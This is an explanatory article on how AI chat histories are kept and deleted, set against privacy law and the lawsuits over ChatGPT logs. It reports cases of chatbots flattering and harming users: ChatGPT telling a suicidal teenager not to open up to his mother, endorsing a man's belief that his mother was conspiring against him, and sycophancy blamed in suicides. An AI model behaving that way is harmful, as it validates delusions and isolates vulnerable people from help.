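# Deletion of AI chat histories and the public study of model failures

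## How AI chats are stored, deleted and kept

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on servers that their makers own or rent. Users' messages and the model's answers pass through those servers, and in most cases the company keeps a copy. A chat record is the stored text of a conversation, along with its date, model version and settings if the company keeps them. The provider is the company that runs the service and stores the record. Providers erase chat records on a schedule, at the user's request and sometimes for reasons of their own.

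Deleting chats protects people, who tell chatbots a great deal about their health and work. It also removes evidence of model failures, meaning outputs or actions that are false, harmful, deceptive or against the user's instructions. Outside researchers (here, academics, journalists and users who study a model without working for its provider) hold few records of their own, so what they can learn depends on how long the provider keeps its copy and who may read it. Both vary with the company, the product and the user's settings, and one conversation often leaves several copies that are deleted on different dates.

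### One conversation and its copies

In a hypothetical case, a man on a blood thinner asks Claude whether he can add a common painkiller, and Claude wrongly answers that the combination is safe. The exchange is saved in his chat history and on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic gives no fixed expiry date for an ordinary chat like this one. If he deletes it, it disappears from his history immediately, and Anthropic erases it from its back-end storage within 30 days, according to the company's *How long do you store my data?*.

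By then, parts of the record may be subject to different retention periods. Anthropic's automated systems look for chats that break its usage policy. When they flag one, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the systems' classification scores for up to seven. A sincere question about medicine breaks no rule, so the systems will probably not flag the painkiller chat. If the man presses the thumbs-down button, Anthropic keeps the data tied to that feedback for five years, but he has no reason to press it unless he notices the error.

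If he has allowed Anthropic to use his chats to improve Claude, the company may keep another copy in its training pipelines for up to five years. This copy is de-identified, meaning that names and other details are removed so that it no longer identifies a person. The permission covers only chats that he starts or resumes after switching the setting on. If he later deletes a chat, Anthropic leaves it out of future training but does not remove it from training runs already under way or models already finished.

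Google also uses human reviewers, who look for model failures. According to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, they assess whether answers were "low-quality, inaccurate, or harmful" and suggest better ones. Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to outside contractors, and keeps reviewed chats for up to three years. Deleting the conversation does not remove the reviewed copy, because that copy is no longer linked to the account. OpenAI makes a similar exception to deletion for chats that it has already de-identified and separated from the account, as does xAI (2025), the maker of the chatbot Grok.

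### What "deleted" can mean

A chat can disappear from the user's view while the provider still has it, as happens with every deletion in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat is removed from the account immediately and permanently deleted within 30 days. The user cannot recover it during that time, even through OpenAI's support staff, so the person most likely to know that something went wrong in the chat has already lost access to it.

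A temporary chat is one that the provider does not save to the user's history and erases after a short period. OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, the same limit that applies to an ordinary chat after the user deletes it. Chats in Grok's version, Private Chat, also stay on xAI's systems for up to 30 days. If the model fails in a temporary chat, the provider can still retrieve the conversation for some weeks, but the user has only what they copied at the time.

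Administrators can still read temporary chats in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that Microsoft sells to employers. In a test described in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot's Temporary Chat* (2025), the writer typed a question into a temporary chat and then retrieved it, with its time and session number, through an interface open to administrators. There were also copies in a hidden folder that Microsoft keeps in the user's mailbox for compliance searches.

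Providers usually erase data from their servers later than users suppose. OpenAI says that its backups may hold a file for up to 30 days after the user deletes it from the Library, where ChatGPT saves files. A court can also suspend erasure altogether by issuing a preservation order, which tells a company to stop deleting data that may be evidence. OpenAI was under such an order during its litigation with The New York Times. Providers can also erase data in bulk. In July 2026, Elon Musk promised to delete everything that users had uploaded until then, after Grok Build, a coding tool from xAI (by then SpaceXAI), was found to be uploading far more of its users' data than it needed. In one test, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), the tool sent 5.1 gigabytes for a task that required 192 kilobytes.

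Under a zero data retention agreement, the provider does not store a business customer's prompts and outputs after answering. Anthropic offers such agreements to customers of its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model, according to its page *How long do you store my organization's data?* Without one, Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions for policy enforcement and legal duties. If a model fails under zero data retention, no later request or court order can recover the exchange from the provider, so the only possible record is in the customer's own logs.

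Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required prompts and responses from its Mythos-class models, its most capable, to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offers them, citing safety. Axios noted that the company did this despite its existing zero data retention agreements with several business customers. In November, Anthropic loosened the rule to let enterprise customers keep the prompts and responses on their own servers (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*).

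A record can also stay closed for years, meaning that the provider keeps it but outsiders cannot read it. Examples include a flagged Claude chat in its second year and a Gemini chat that a reviewer read before the user deleted it. To an outside researcher, a closed record looks the same as an erased one because neither can be read. But a court, a new law or a change of company policy can open a closed record, while an erased one cannot be recovered. Arguments about deletion often conflate the two, although they require different remedies.

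### The rules in December 2026

Microsoft replaced its consumer Copilot app on 18 August 2026, and the two versions follow different rules. In the older app, Microsoft stores conversations for 18 months by default and trains its models on them unless the user opts out or belongs to an excluded group, such as people under 18. In the new app, Microsoft does not use prompts and responses to train foundation models, the large general models that Copilot runs on. Its instructions for managing chat history in the new app give no default storage period. Users can bring their old chats across only if they sign in to the new app by 31 December 2026.

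xAI's questions and answers for consumers date from May 2025, but the consumer terms that ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, has on record contain the same limit of up to 30 days for private and deleted chats. For business customers, ConductAtlas quotes an xAI clause that promises deletion within 30 days of the end of a session, with exceptions.

| Service | Ordinary chat | After the user deletes it | Temporary chat | Flagged for safety | Used for training or human review | Business use |
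|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Until the user deletes it | Erased within 30 days | Up to 30 days | Longer if security requires; no limit stated | De-identified copies exempt from deletion; no limit stated | Employer's retention policy applies |
| Claude (Anthropic) | No fixed limit; user can delete at any time | Erased within 30 days | "Incognito"; not used for training | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 | Up to 5 years, de-identified | 30 days for the API; zero data retention by agreement, with limits for the strongest models |
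| Gemini (Google) | 18 months; user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Leaves the activity log; reviewed copies stay | 72 hours in the August 2026 notice; see below | Longer if needed against abuse; no limit stated | Reviewed chats up to 3 years | Separate terms |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 18 months in the older app; none stated for the new one | No period stated | At work: hidden from the user, open to administrators | Human review, with no opt-out, in the older app; no period stated | Older app: training unless the user opts out. New app: no training of foundation models | Employer sets the period |
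| Grok (xAI) | Until the user deletes it | Erased within 30 days | Up to 30 days | Longer if safety requires; no limit stated | De-identified copies exempt from deletion; no limit stated | Within 30 days of the session, with exceptions |

Google's policy on temporary chats is the least settled. Until November 2026 it kept them for 72 hours, along with chats from users who had switched off Keep Activity, the setting that saves their history. It then announced that it would keep chats for about two months even with history off, according to International Business Times' *Google Extends Gemini Chat Retention To Two Months, Even With History Off* (2026). The same update lets users choose separately whether to keep a history and whether to allow training on it, according to an article from The Register quoted in lamplighter's news forum post *Opting Out of Gemini Tracking?* (2026). Before the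 update, users who wanted to keep their chats out of training also had to give up their history, and with it any evidence of the model's mistakes.

Claude's "30 days or five years" means different things in different products. In the chat app, the 30 days run from when the user deletes a chat. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Anthropic's *Data usage* gives 30 days as the whole retention period for consumers who have refused training, and five years for those who have allowed it.

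The providers in the table are exact about what happens when a user deletes a chat and much vaguer about the exceptions. Anthropic and Google give specific periods for some exceptions. OpenAI and xAI say only that they may keep a chat longer for security or legal reasons, or once they have de-identified it. The long periods mostly apply to chats that a filter flagged, a reviewer sampled or a training pipeline took in. If nobody reports an ordinary wrong answer, most of these services keep it until the user deletes it.

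### What outlasts a deleted chat

Many chatbots now carry information from one conversation to the next. The software extracts details that seem useful, such as a planned trip or a preferred style of answer, and stores them in a memory summary separate from the chat. It can then use the summary in later conversations without reopening the original text. Deleting the chat may not delete the summary. In *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation*, Rojas (2026) found from OpenAI's help pages that ChatGPT's summary can survive for 30 more days. Similarly, a document that ChatGPT has saved to the Library stays there until the user deletes it separately.

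When a user stops Copilot from drawing on past chats, Microsoft deletes the inferences it has made from them after 30 days, but restores them if the user turns the setting back on within that time. The new consumer app has a separate setting for saved memories. According to Microsoft, turning it off stops Copilot from saving more memories but keeps existing ones until the user deletes them.

A surviving summary is a poor substitute for the chat when someone is investigating a failure. It might show that the man in the example takes a blood thinner, but it would not show what he asked about the painkiller or what the model replied.

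Deleting a chat from the training text changes what the next model will learn, but it does not change a model already trained on that chat. During training, software runs through a large body of text and adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its answers. Each conversation changes many weights slightly, and its effect mixes with the effects of all the other text, so the finished model contains no file of the chat that an engineer could find and remove. The remaining influence is also of little help to an investigator, because it is not a transcript of the conversation. Microsoft says its own models learn general relationships in language and "do not store or have access to the original training data".

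### Session logs on the user's own machine

Coding agents, in which a model reads files, writes code and runs commands on the user's behalf, add a copy that chatbots lack. Claude Code writes a log of each session to the user's own disk, so no provider has to grant access to it. Anthropic warns that anything passing through one of the agent's tools ends up in the log unencrypted, including file contents, command output and pasted text. The log is unusually good material for studying failures because it records what the agent did as well as what it told the user.

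By default, though, Claude Code deletes these logs too, after 30 days. Users can change this limit with the cleanupPeriodDays setting, but the minimum is one day, and a value of zero produces an error. The software developer Willison (2025), who had 379 megabytes of such logs, pointed out that users cannot turn deletion off entirely but can postpone it for 274 years by setting the limit to 99,999 days.

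The cleanup runs when the program starts. dev.ua's *Claude Code users complain that their chat history is mysteriously disappearing* relays user complaints, collected by The Register, that the program has no recycle bin and does not list what it deleted. One user found that it measures a session's age by the date its file last changed, so a backup or synchronisation tool that resets this date can make a current session look old enough to delete. Anthropic replied that the logs can contain source code and passwords, that the retention period balances recovering recent work against leaving such data on disk, and that the rule has applied since launch.

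Recent versions of Claude Code keep the logs of sessions that the user started or last continued in Claude Desktop or Cowork, two other Anthropic applications, regardless of age unless someone sets a limit. The cleanup also leaves the agent's memory files in place, so here too a summary can remain after the conversation it was based on is deleted. An employer can set its own retention period on staff machines, and a user can stop the program from writing logs at all.

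Anthropic's servers hold a separate copy of the session, which follows the rules for the user's account. For consumers who have refused training and business customers on standard terms, Anthropic keeps this copy for 30 days, the same as the local log. If they leave the default settings in place, both copies of a failed session are gone after about a month. If a user reports the failure with the program's feedback command, Anthropic receives a transcript and keeps it for five years, but no one outside the company can access that copy.

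### Who can read a record

Users can read a chat and show it to others while it remains in their history. They can copy the text or, on Grok and several other services, create a shared link, which is a web address where others can read a copy of the conversation. xAI warns that search engines may index links that users post publicly, and it lets users revoke their links later.

An employer may also be able to read chats on a work account. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, administrators can search prompts and responses, and the organisation uses Microsoft's retention policies to set how long they are kept. The employer may therefore still be able to read a chat after a worker deletes it.

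A provider's automated classifiers process chats from the start, and some of its staff can read a portion of them. xAI says a limited number of authorised personnel may look at conversations to improve the model, investigate misuse or meet legal obligations. Google's reviewers include contractors, and switching off Keep Activity does not rule out safety review. Anthropic logs every access to the chats it must keep from its strongest models, and reviewers cannot alter the log. After a user deletes a chat, these employees and contractors may be the only people who can still read it, usually for some weeks, but for years if the company has flagged or reviewed it. Courts and public authorities can demand whatever still exists.

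Outside researchers can sometimes read chats by invitation. Microsoft says that, for the older Copilot app, it works with external research organisations, which can review conversation logs to learn, for instance, how people use the chatbot to look for extremist content. Microsoft chooses these partners. Without an invitation or a legal right of access, an outside researcher can read a chat only if a user still has it and shares it.

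## The case for deleting chats: privacy

The privacy argument for deletion is that people tell chatbots things they tell no one else. A company that stores those conversations can lose them to hackers, hand them to a court, let its staff read them or use them in ways the user never agreed to. People also ask less when they expect others to read their chats, so storage harms users even if nobody does. On this view, a provider should erase a chat once the user no longer needs it.

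There is good evidence that people confide in chatbots. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, wrote in 2025 that tens of millions of Americans used ChatGPT for medical and financial information, and that even trivial chats about holidays or daily habits build up into "a comprehensive portrait of a person's entire life". People also seem to confide in software partly because it is not a person. In *It's Only a Computer*, a 2014 experiment by Lucas, Gratch and colleagues, participants talked to an on-screen interviewer. Those who thought software ran the interviewer reported less fear of disclosing things, and showed more sadness, than those who thought a human was operating it. If people open up because they believe nobody is listening, letting a person read their chats later breaks the condition on which they spoke.

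Stored chats have leaked. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left a database open to the internet. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats. The EFF also warns that companies can sell retained data, disclose it to the police or use it to target advertising.

Erasure is less obviously the right remedy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called for an "AI privilege" and wrote that talking to an AI "should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor", VentureBeat reported. But doctors and lawyers keep files for years, and the law protects their clients by limiting who may read those files. Altman's comparison therefore supports confidentiality more than deletion. Advocates of deletion must also argue that limits on access fail too often to be relied on. Most of their evidence for this comes from OpenAI's recent history.

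### The European rules

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, turns much of this argument into legal duties. Under its principle of data minimisation, a company may process personal data only if it is "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for a stated purpose. Under storage limitation, the company may keep data that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires. A separate rule restricts uses that are incompatible with the original purpose. Under the right to erasure in Article 17, people can demand that a company delete their data without undue delay when, for example, the company no longer needs it or they withdraw the consent on which the company relied.

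When the man asked Claude about a painkiller, Anthropic's initial purpose for using his text was to answer his question. Once Claude has answered, Anthropic needs another purpose under the GDPR to keep the text, such as showing him his history, catching abuse or improving the model. The GDPR sets no fixed time limit for any of these. A company that can defend a long-lasting purpose can defend keeping the text for a long time, so in practice the argument is about which purposes count as necessary.

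The right to erasure also has exceptions, including for legal claims and scientific research. The regulation does not apply to data that no longer identifies anyone, so it covers the de-identified copies that several providers exempt from deletion only if those copies can still be linked to a person.

### The order to stop deleting

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles to train their models, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers say that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces their text and that chat records would show how often. Parties to an American lawsuit must preserve material that may be evidence. OpenAI, meanwhile, kept deleting chats under its ordinary policy.

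On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it, according to the paragraph quoted in Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*. It covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most API customers, but not the Enterprise and Edu plans or customers with zero data retention agreements, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). Ordinary users therefore lost the ability to delete their data, while institutions that had negotiated their own terms kept it. OpenAI did not tell the affected users until 5 June, more than three weeks after the order.

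OpenAI objected that the preservation order forced it to break its promises to users and was based on speculation about what the deleted chats contained. It also argued that holding billions of extra records was disproportionate and would increase the damage from any breach. The EFF accepted that courts can issue narrow preservation orders but called this one far too broad. It said the court had relied on an unsupported assertion that people who delete chats are probably infringers trying to "cover their tracks".

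The publishers replied that automatic deletion was destroying evidence. OpenAI denied this, saying there was no proof that anyone had deliberately deleted infringing content, as The Decoder reported. Both could be right, because a deletion schedule removes relevant chats along with all the others, whether or not anyone intends it to. Only OpenAI had copies, and Wang found reason to believe that evidence could be lost.

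At a hearing on 27 May she described the order as temporary and told the parties to plan a sampling test of whether deleted chats differed materially from the ones OpenAI kept. If the chats did not differ, the remaining ones could stand in for the deleted ones, and there would be little reason to keep every chat.

District Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees the case, refused in late June to lift the order. He noted that OpenAI's own terms allowed it to keep data for legal reasons. The order raised a further problem for European users, because a foreign court's order does not automatically override their rights under the GDPR. In its Q&A for users, OpenAI did not say whether the order violated the GDPR, only that it had to follow the law and that the demand did not match its privacy standards.

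On 9 October 2025 the court released OpenAI from the order, with some exceptions, ending its duty to keep new chats as of 26 September. Later in October the company said it would still hold a limited set of user data from April to September 2025 because the Times continued to demand it. Only a small legal and security team could open that data. OpenAI said it no longer had to retain conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

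### Twenty million chats

The publishers also wanted to read chats, which raised a more direct privacy problem than storing them. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), the Times first asked for 1.4 billion conversations. In July 2025 the publishers asked the court to order OpenAI to hand over a sample of 120 million. OpenAI offered to provide 20 million after removing personal details, and cited the computer scientist Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick, who considered a sample of that size statistically valid. OpenAI estimated that preparing 20 million would take about 12 weeks and preparing 120 million about 36. The publishers accepted the smaller number but reserved the right to ask for more.

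In October OpenAI instead offered to search the 20 million chats itself and hand over only those that involved the publishers' work. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) notes that when one side controls the search tool, the other may be unable to check that the results are complete. On 7 November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. She reasoned that even chats containing none of the publishers' text were relevant, because they could bear on OpenAI's defence that its copying was fair use, an American legal doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying.

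Wang thought three safeguards met the privacy concern. The sample was a small fraction of the tens of billions of chats OpenAI held, the company would de-identify it, and a protective order restricted what the publishers' lawyers could do with it. She refused to reconsider in December, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes him as saying that she had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests against the relevance of the documents". OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about secret wiretaps, but Stein said that case was different because ChatGPT's users had given their conversations to the company voluntarily.

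That reasoning strengthens the case for deletion. If a court treats a question about a symptom as text the user voluntarily gave to a company, users cannot rely on the subject being intimate to keep it out of a lawsuit. The safeguards may also be inadequate. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a commentary on the November ruling, argues that researchers can link much of almost any "anonymized" dataset back to individuals.

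OpenAI complied. Its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes access controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing material not directly relevant. The company also complains that both Wang and the Times pointed to Anthropic, which had agreed to produce five million of its users' conversations in a different case.

The sample covers December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out temporary chats, deleted chats and Enterprise chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. Deleting a conversation therefore kept it out of this disclosure, as the privacy argument would predict. The chats that the 2025 order saved from deletion were too recent to be in the sample, so lawyers for the Times did not read them as part of it. The harm to those users was months of added risk and a broken promise.

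### The dispute in 2026

In January 2026 the publishers asked the court to hold OpenAI in contempt, according to Hoodline's *Chicago Tribune Joins Big City Brawl Over OpenAI’s Missing ChatGPT Logs* (2026). They said OpenAI had let millions of logs be deleted, had swapped at least a million of the requested chats for different ones and had blacked out so much text that they could not test its defences. In March Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million more logs, all from before it introduced a filter to block regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). She put off deciding on sanctions.

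On 9 July the publishers filed a fuller motion for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They say that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations or compressed them so that nobody could search them, and that it kept deleting conversations after the May 2025 order. They also say that OpenAI told the court it could not search its logs for their articles when it already had, "all the while accusing News Plaintiffs of invading user privacy". They rely on an OpenAI witness's second deposition, in April 2026, though much of his testimony is redacted in the public version of the motion. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" (World IP Review, *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*).

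The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats and to find that the logs show, or would have shown, substantial copying. If the court agrees, OpenAI will have to defend itself against an assumption about records it can no longer produce. The motion also shows a problem with letting providers speak for their users' privacy. Deleting a chat can protect both the user and the company's legal position, and an outsider cannot tell from the deletion which one the company meant to protect.

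By 2 November 2026 the judge had still not ruled on whether to decide the case without a trial, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). By then the EFF was among the organisations backing OpenAI on fair use, a separate question from its objection to the preservation order. OpenAI's timeline for 2026 lists no ruling on sanctions, but OpenAI chose which events to include.

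### Project Lily

People may read stored chats even when there is no lawsuit. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, September 2026) reported, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation. The contractors rate and criticise the model's replies to help the company improve them. They do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not "imagine some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review.

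*Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) cites a 2025 ruling by the EU's top court that the company that collects people's data is responsible for informing them. In this case, that company is OpenAI.

Project Lily is good evidence that strangers read stored chats and that many users do not expect it. Cox's report does not identify a user harmed as a result. Faster deletion would have done little to prevent the reading, because a contractor can open a chat well within 30 days and OpenAI exempts de-identified copies from deletion. Asking users for clear permission, or letting fewer people see the text, would address the problem more directly.

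The contractors were also looking for model failures. According to the documents, they were training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter and agree with users. Plaintiffs in several lawsuits partly blame an earlier model's sycophancy for users' suicides. If OpenAI had erased those chats as soon as ChatGPT replied, its reviewers would have had to work from invented conversations or the few that users chose to report.

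### Whether people ask less when they expect an audience

The EFF warned that the 2025 order "risks chilling beneficial uses" of ChatGPT but cited no study. The best-known evidence for such an effect comes from the months after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance. Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) tracked visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects and found a sudden drop after the revelations. Marthews and Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* studied Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries. Searches fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Outside the United States, searches for personally embarrassing terms fell too.

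Those studies support the general idea, but their settings differ from a chatbot's. Snowden's revelations concerned a government that could arrest people, and they dominated the news for months. A company, its contractors and perhaps a newspaper's lawyers might read a ChatGPT user's chats, but the user may never have heard of any of them. The experiment by Lucas and colleagues is closer because its participants were talking to a machine, but it tested the effect of believing that a human was operating the interviewer at the time, not that someone might read a transcript months later.

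ChatGPT's user numbers show no mass departure. OpenAI counted 800 million weekly users in November 2025, after the preservation order had ended, and more than a billion by late 2026. But these totals do not show whether people stopped asking sensitive questions, since someone who no longer asks about an abortion or a debt may still ask for recipes. A better test would compare the share of sensitive questions before and after 5 June 2025, when OpenAI told users that it was keeping their deleted chats. Only OpenAI has the records to make that comparison.

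The privacy argument also has some internal tension. People censor themselves for fear of being read only if they know that others read their chats, and Cox's source thought most users did not know. Greater secrecy therefore strengthens the complaint about consent but weakens the claim about self-censorship. Self-censorship by chatbot users is a reasonable guess that has not yet been measured directly. If it does occur, it harms research as well as users, because a provider that keeps every chat will have fewer of the sensitive conversations in which a wrong answer does the most damage.

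### Chats that the operator cannot read

Some privacy advocates want to go beyond deletion and make providers unable to read chats. Messaging apps such as Signal already do this for conversations between people. The sender's phone encrypts the message, the recipient's phone decrypts it, and the company relays text that it cannot read. With a chatbot, however, the recipient is the model, which usually runs on the company's servers and needs readable text.

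The simpler solution is to encrypt the saved copy with a key that only the user holds. Proton, a Swiss company best known for encrypted email, launched a chatbot called Lumo in 2025 that stores chat histories this way. Its servers still handle readable text while the model generates an answer.

Other services also try to protect the text during that time. They run the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor whose memory the server's operator cannot inspect. Before sending a message, the user's app gets a signed fingerprint of the software inside from the chip and checks it against the published version. Confer, a chatbot from Signal's co-founder Moxie Marlinspike, uses this method. The user still has to trust the chip's maker and hope the published code has no flaws.

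In the November 2025 post where it attacked the Times's demand for 20 million chats, OpenAI also announced a long-term plan to encrypt messages on the user's device. It said this would help keep them "inaccessible to anyone else, even OpenAI". It also promised automated systems to detect safety problems, with a small team of reviewers for the most serious cases, such as threats to someone's life. To keep both promises, OpenAI would need software that processes the readable text and passes some of it to a human, so the encryption would have a built-in exception. The plan would also help OpenAI in court, because a company cannot be made to hand over the contents of logs it is unable to read.

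Encryption of this kind would end most of the provider's own research into model failures. Its staff could not sample ordinary conversations for wrong answers, or look up a chat after a complaint unless the user submitted the chat. Software inside the sealed environment could count events and release the totals, but only for events that engineers had thought to look for. By contrast, Anthropic's rule for its most capable models requires chats to be kept for 30 days.

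Courts would have to seek the text from users one by one. Outside researchers would lose less, because they mostly depend on users already. In one respect they would be better off than under early deletion, because a user can keep a complete encrypted history for years and give it to a researcher at any time. But the man on the blood thinner would have to connect a later bleed with an answer he had trusted before he knew to share his history.

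## The case for keeping chats as evidence

A conversation with a chatbot has no bystanders, so if it ends badly, the text is usually the only account of what the model said. Users can keep their own histories, but in many of the worst cases the user has died or never noticed that something went wrong, and so can't give the history to an investigator. The provider also holds the text, but it may be at fault, and if it alone decides what to keep and show, nobody else can check its account. People who make this argument conclude that some records must be kept and that someone independent of the provider must be able to read them.

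That conclusion doesn't require making chats public, since the independent reader could be a judge or a coroner. It also doesn't set a retention period, but 30 days seems short because relatives and police often learn about the chats only after the harm. Mathias Habib was 15 when he died by suicide after three months of conversations with ChatGPT, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that sued OpenAI over his death in October. The group, which speaks for one side of the case, says a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If the police were right, the people around him had little to notice outside the chats.

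Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, speaks about conflicts of interest from experience. In Brumfiel's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026), he describes "the moral hazard that comes with centralizing authority over safety" in such a company. The only people examining the safety systems, he said in Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), are "the same people who make money from it". Marple now co-directs a nonprofit that looks for AI risks, so he has a stake in outside scrutiny. His preferred remedy is a law requiring companies to report violent threats, which is different from keeping chats. A conflict of interest does not prove that anyone behaved badly, but it is a reason to want someone outside the company to review the chats as well, and several court cases show what happens with and without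 that review.

### Two families and the full history

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents searched his phone for an explanation and found months of conversations with ChatGPT, which ran to more than 3,000 pages when printed. They sued OpenAI that August and quoted passages from the chats, including one in which the chatbot advised him not to open up to his mother.

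OpenAI answered in November that the parents had quoted their son's chats selectively. Its lawyers argued that his full chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company filed the transcripts with the court under seal, so the public could not read them.

Both accounts of the chats can be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line 100 times and once tell a boy to keep his feelings from his family. To judge which mattered more, a reader needs to know the order of the messages and what the boy had written just before each reply. OpenAI's demand for context is therefore a good argument for keeping whole conversations.

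Deletion could also have destroyed the evidence in the Raine case. The parents were not looking for a chatbot's mistakes, and they found the conversations only because their son had left them in his history. If he had used temporary chats, they would have found nothing on his phone to make them suspicious, and OpenAI would soon have deleted its own copy.

The second family had much less evidence. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. He had posted videos online in which he scrolled through conversations where ChatGPT endorsed his belief that people around him, including his mother, were conspiring against him. The public chats contain no discussion of killing his mother or himself, and they do not cover his last days.

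Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025. The estate said OpenAI knew what ChatGPT had told Soelberg just before the killing and had declined to provide the full chat history. Ars Technica, reporting on the suit that month, contrasted this refusal with OpenAI's insistence in the Raine case that a fair judgment required the whole record.

The two positions are less contradictory than they look. The Raines already had their son's chats, and OpenAI gave the transcripts to a court that could control who read them. Adams's estate represented the victim, not the account holder, and a company would protect its users badly if it gave their conversations to anyone with a serious grievance. Still, OpenAI argued for the complete record when that helped its defence, and at the time of the Adams suit it alone was still deciding what the family could see.

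Litigation can take that decision away from the company, because each side must give the other relevant evidence during the stage called discovery. But a family has to sue first, and its complaint must already allege facts that would make the company liable. The Raines could quote from thousands of pages of chats, but Adams's estate had to build its case on what Soelberg had chosen to post, which is a poor guide to what he kept private.

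Soelberg's estate accused OpenAI of withholding his last chats, not of erasing them. Under its ordinary rules, though, OpenAI would have erased any chat he deleted in his last week by early September, three months before the estate sued. A preservation order in the New York Times lawsuit happened to be in force that summer, so OpenAI had to keep such chats.

### Why the Tumbler Ridge chats survived

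On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. OpenAI's vice-president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and human reviewers had then examined it (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold at the time for telling the police. O'Leary added that OpenAI would report the same account today under its revised criteria.

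Seven families sued in April, 30 more plaintiffs followed on 2 September, and the province sued in October. The plaintiffs give a different account of the review, alleging that OpenAI's investigators decided the chats "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the police. According to the September complaints, the company's global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators to protect OpenAI's image. The plaintiffs make their claim about Lehane "on information and belief", meaning they believe it but cannot yet prove it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the decision, and that the investigators report to Kwon himself.

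The chats can settle part of this dispute. An independent reader can examine the chats the reviewers had in June 2025 and judge whether they amounted to a credible threat. The chats cannot show who made the decision or why, so the plaintiffs also need internal messages and testimony.

Nobody could make the comparison if OpenAI had erased the account when banning it. A ban stops a user from logging in but does not require the company to delete anything, and OpenAI could keep chats like these under its security exception. The preservation order in the New York Times case also covered that June. Van Rootselaar's second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public, was subject to the same rules as any other account.

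After the attack, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police with information about the banned account (CP24, 2026), and it told them about the second account when it found it. The premier of British Columbia said that police were also seeking orders to preserve evidence held by AI companies (Government of British Columbia, 2026), but his statement does not establish that a court granted any. Such an order could protect only what still existed in February. By then, OpenAI had kept the first account's chats for eight months under its own policies and an order from an unrelated copyright case.

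If OpenAI had applied its usual 30-day deletion period from the date of the ban, it would have erased the banned user's chats in July 2025, seven months before the attack. Outsiders would then have had only the company's word that its reviewers saw no credible plan. This is good evidence for keeping chats that a provider has judged serious enough to ban someone over, but much weaker evidence for keeping everyone else's.

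### The attempt to seal them

The plaintiffs quoted the chats in their court filings, and OpenAI and Sam Altman asked the court to keep those passages secret. American courts presume that filings are open, so a party that wants to seal them must give specific and compelling reasons. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled on 3 December 2026 that the defendants had not given such reasons (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

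To support sealing, OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, the continuing RCMP investigation and the Stored Communications Act, an American law that limits which user communications certain service providers may disclose. Corley called the reference to the provincial law "vague". In more than a month, no person or public body in the province had claimed a privacy interest. The RCMP had not asked for sealing, and the province opposed it.

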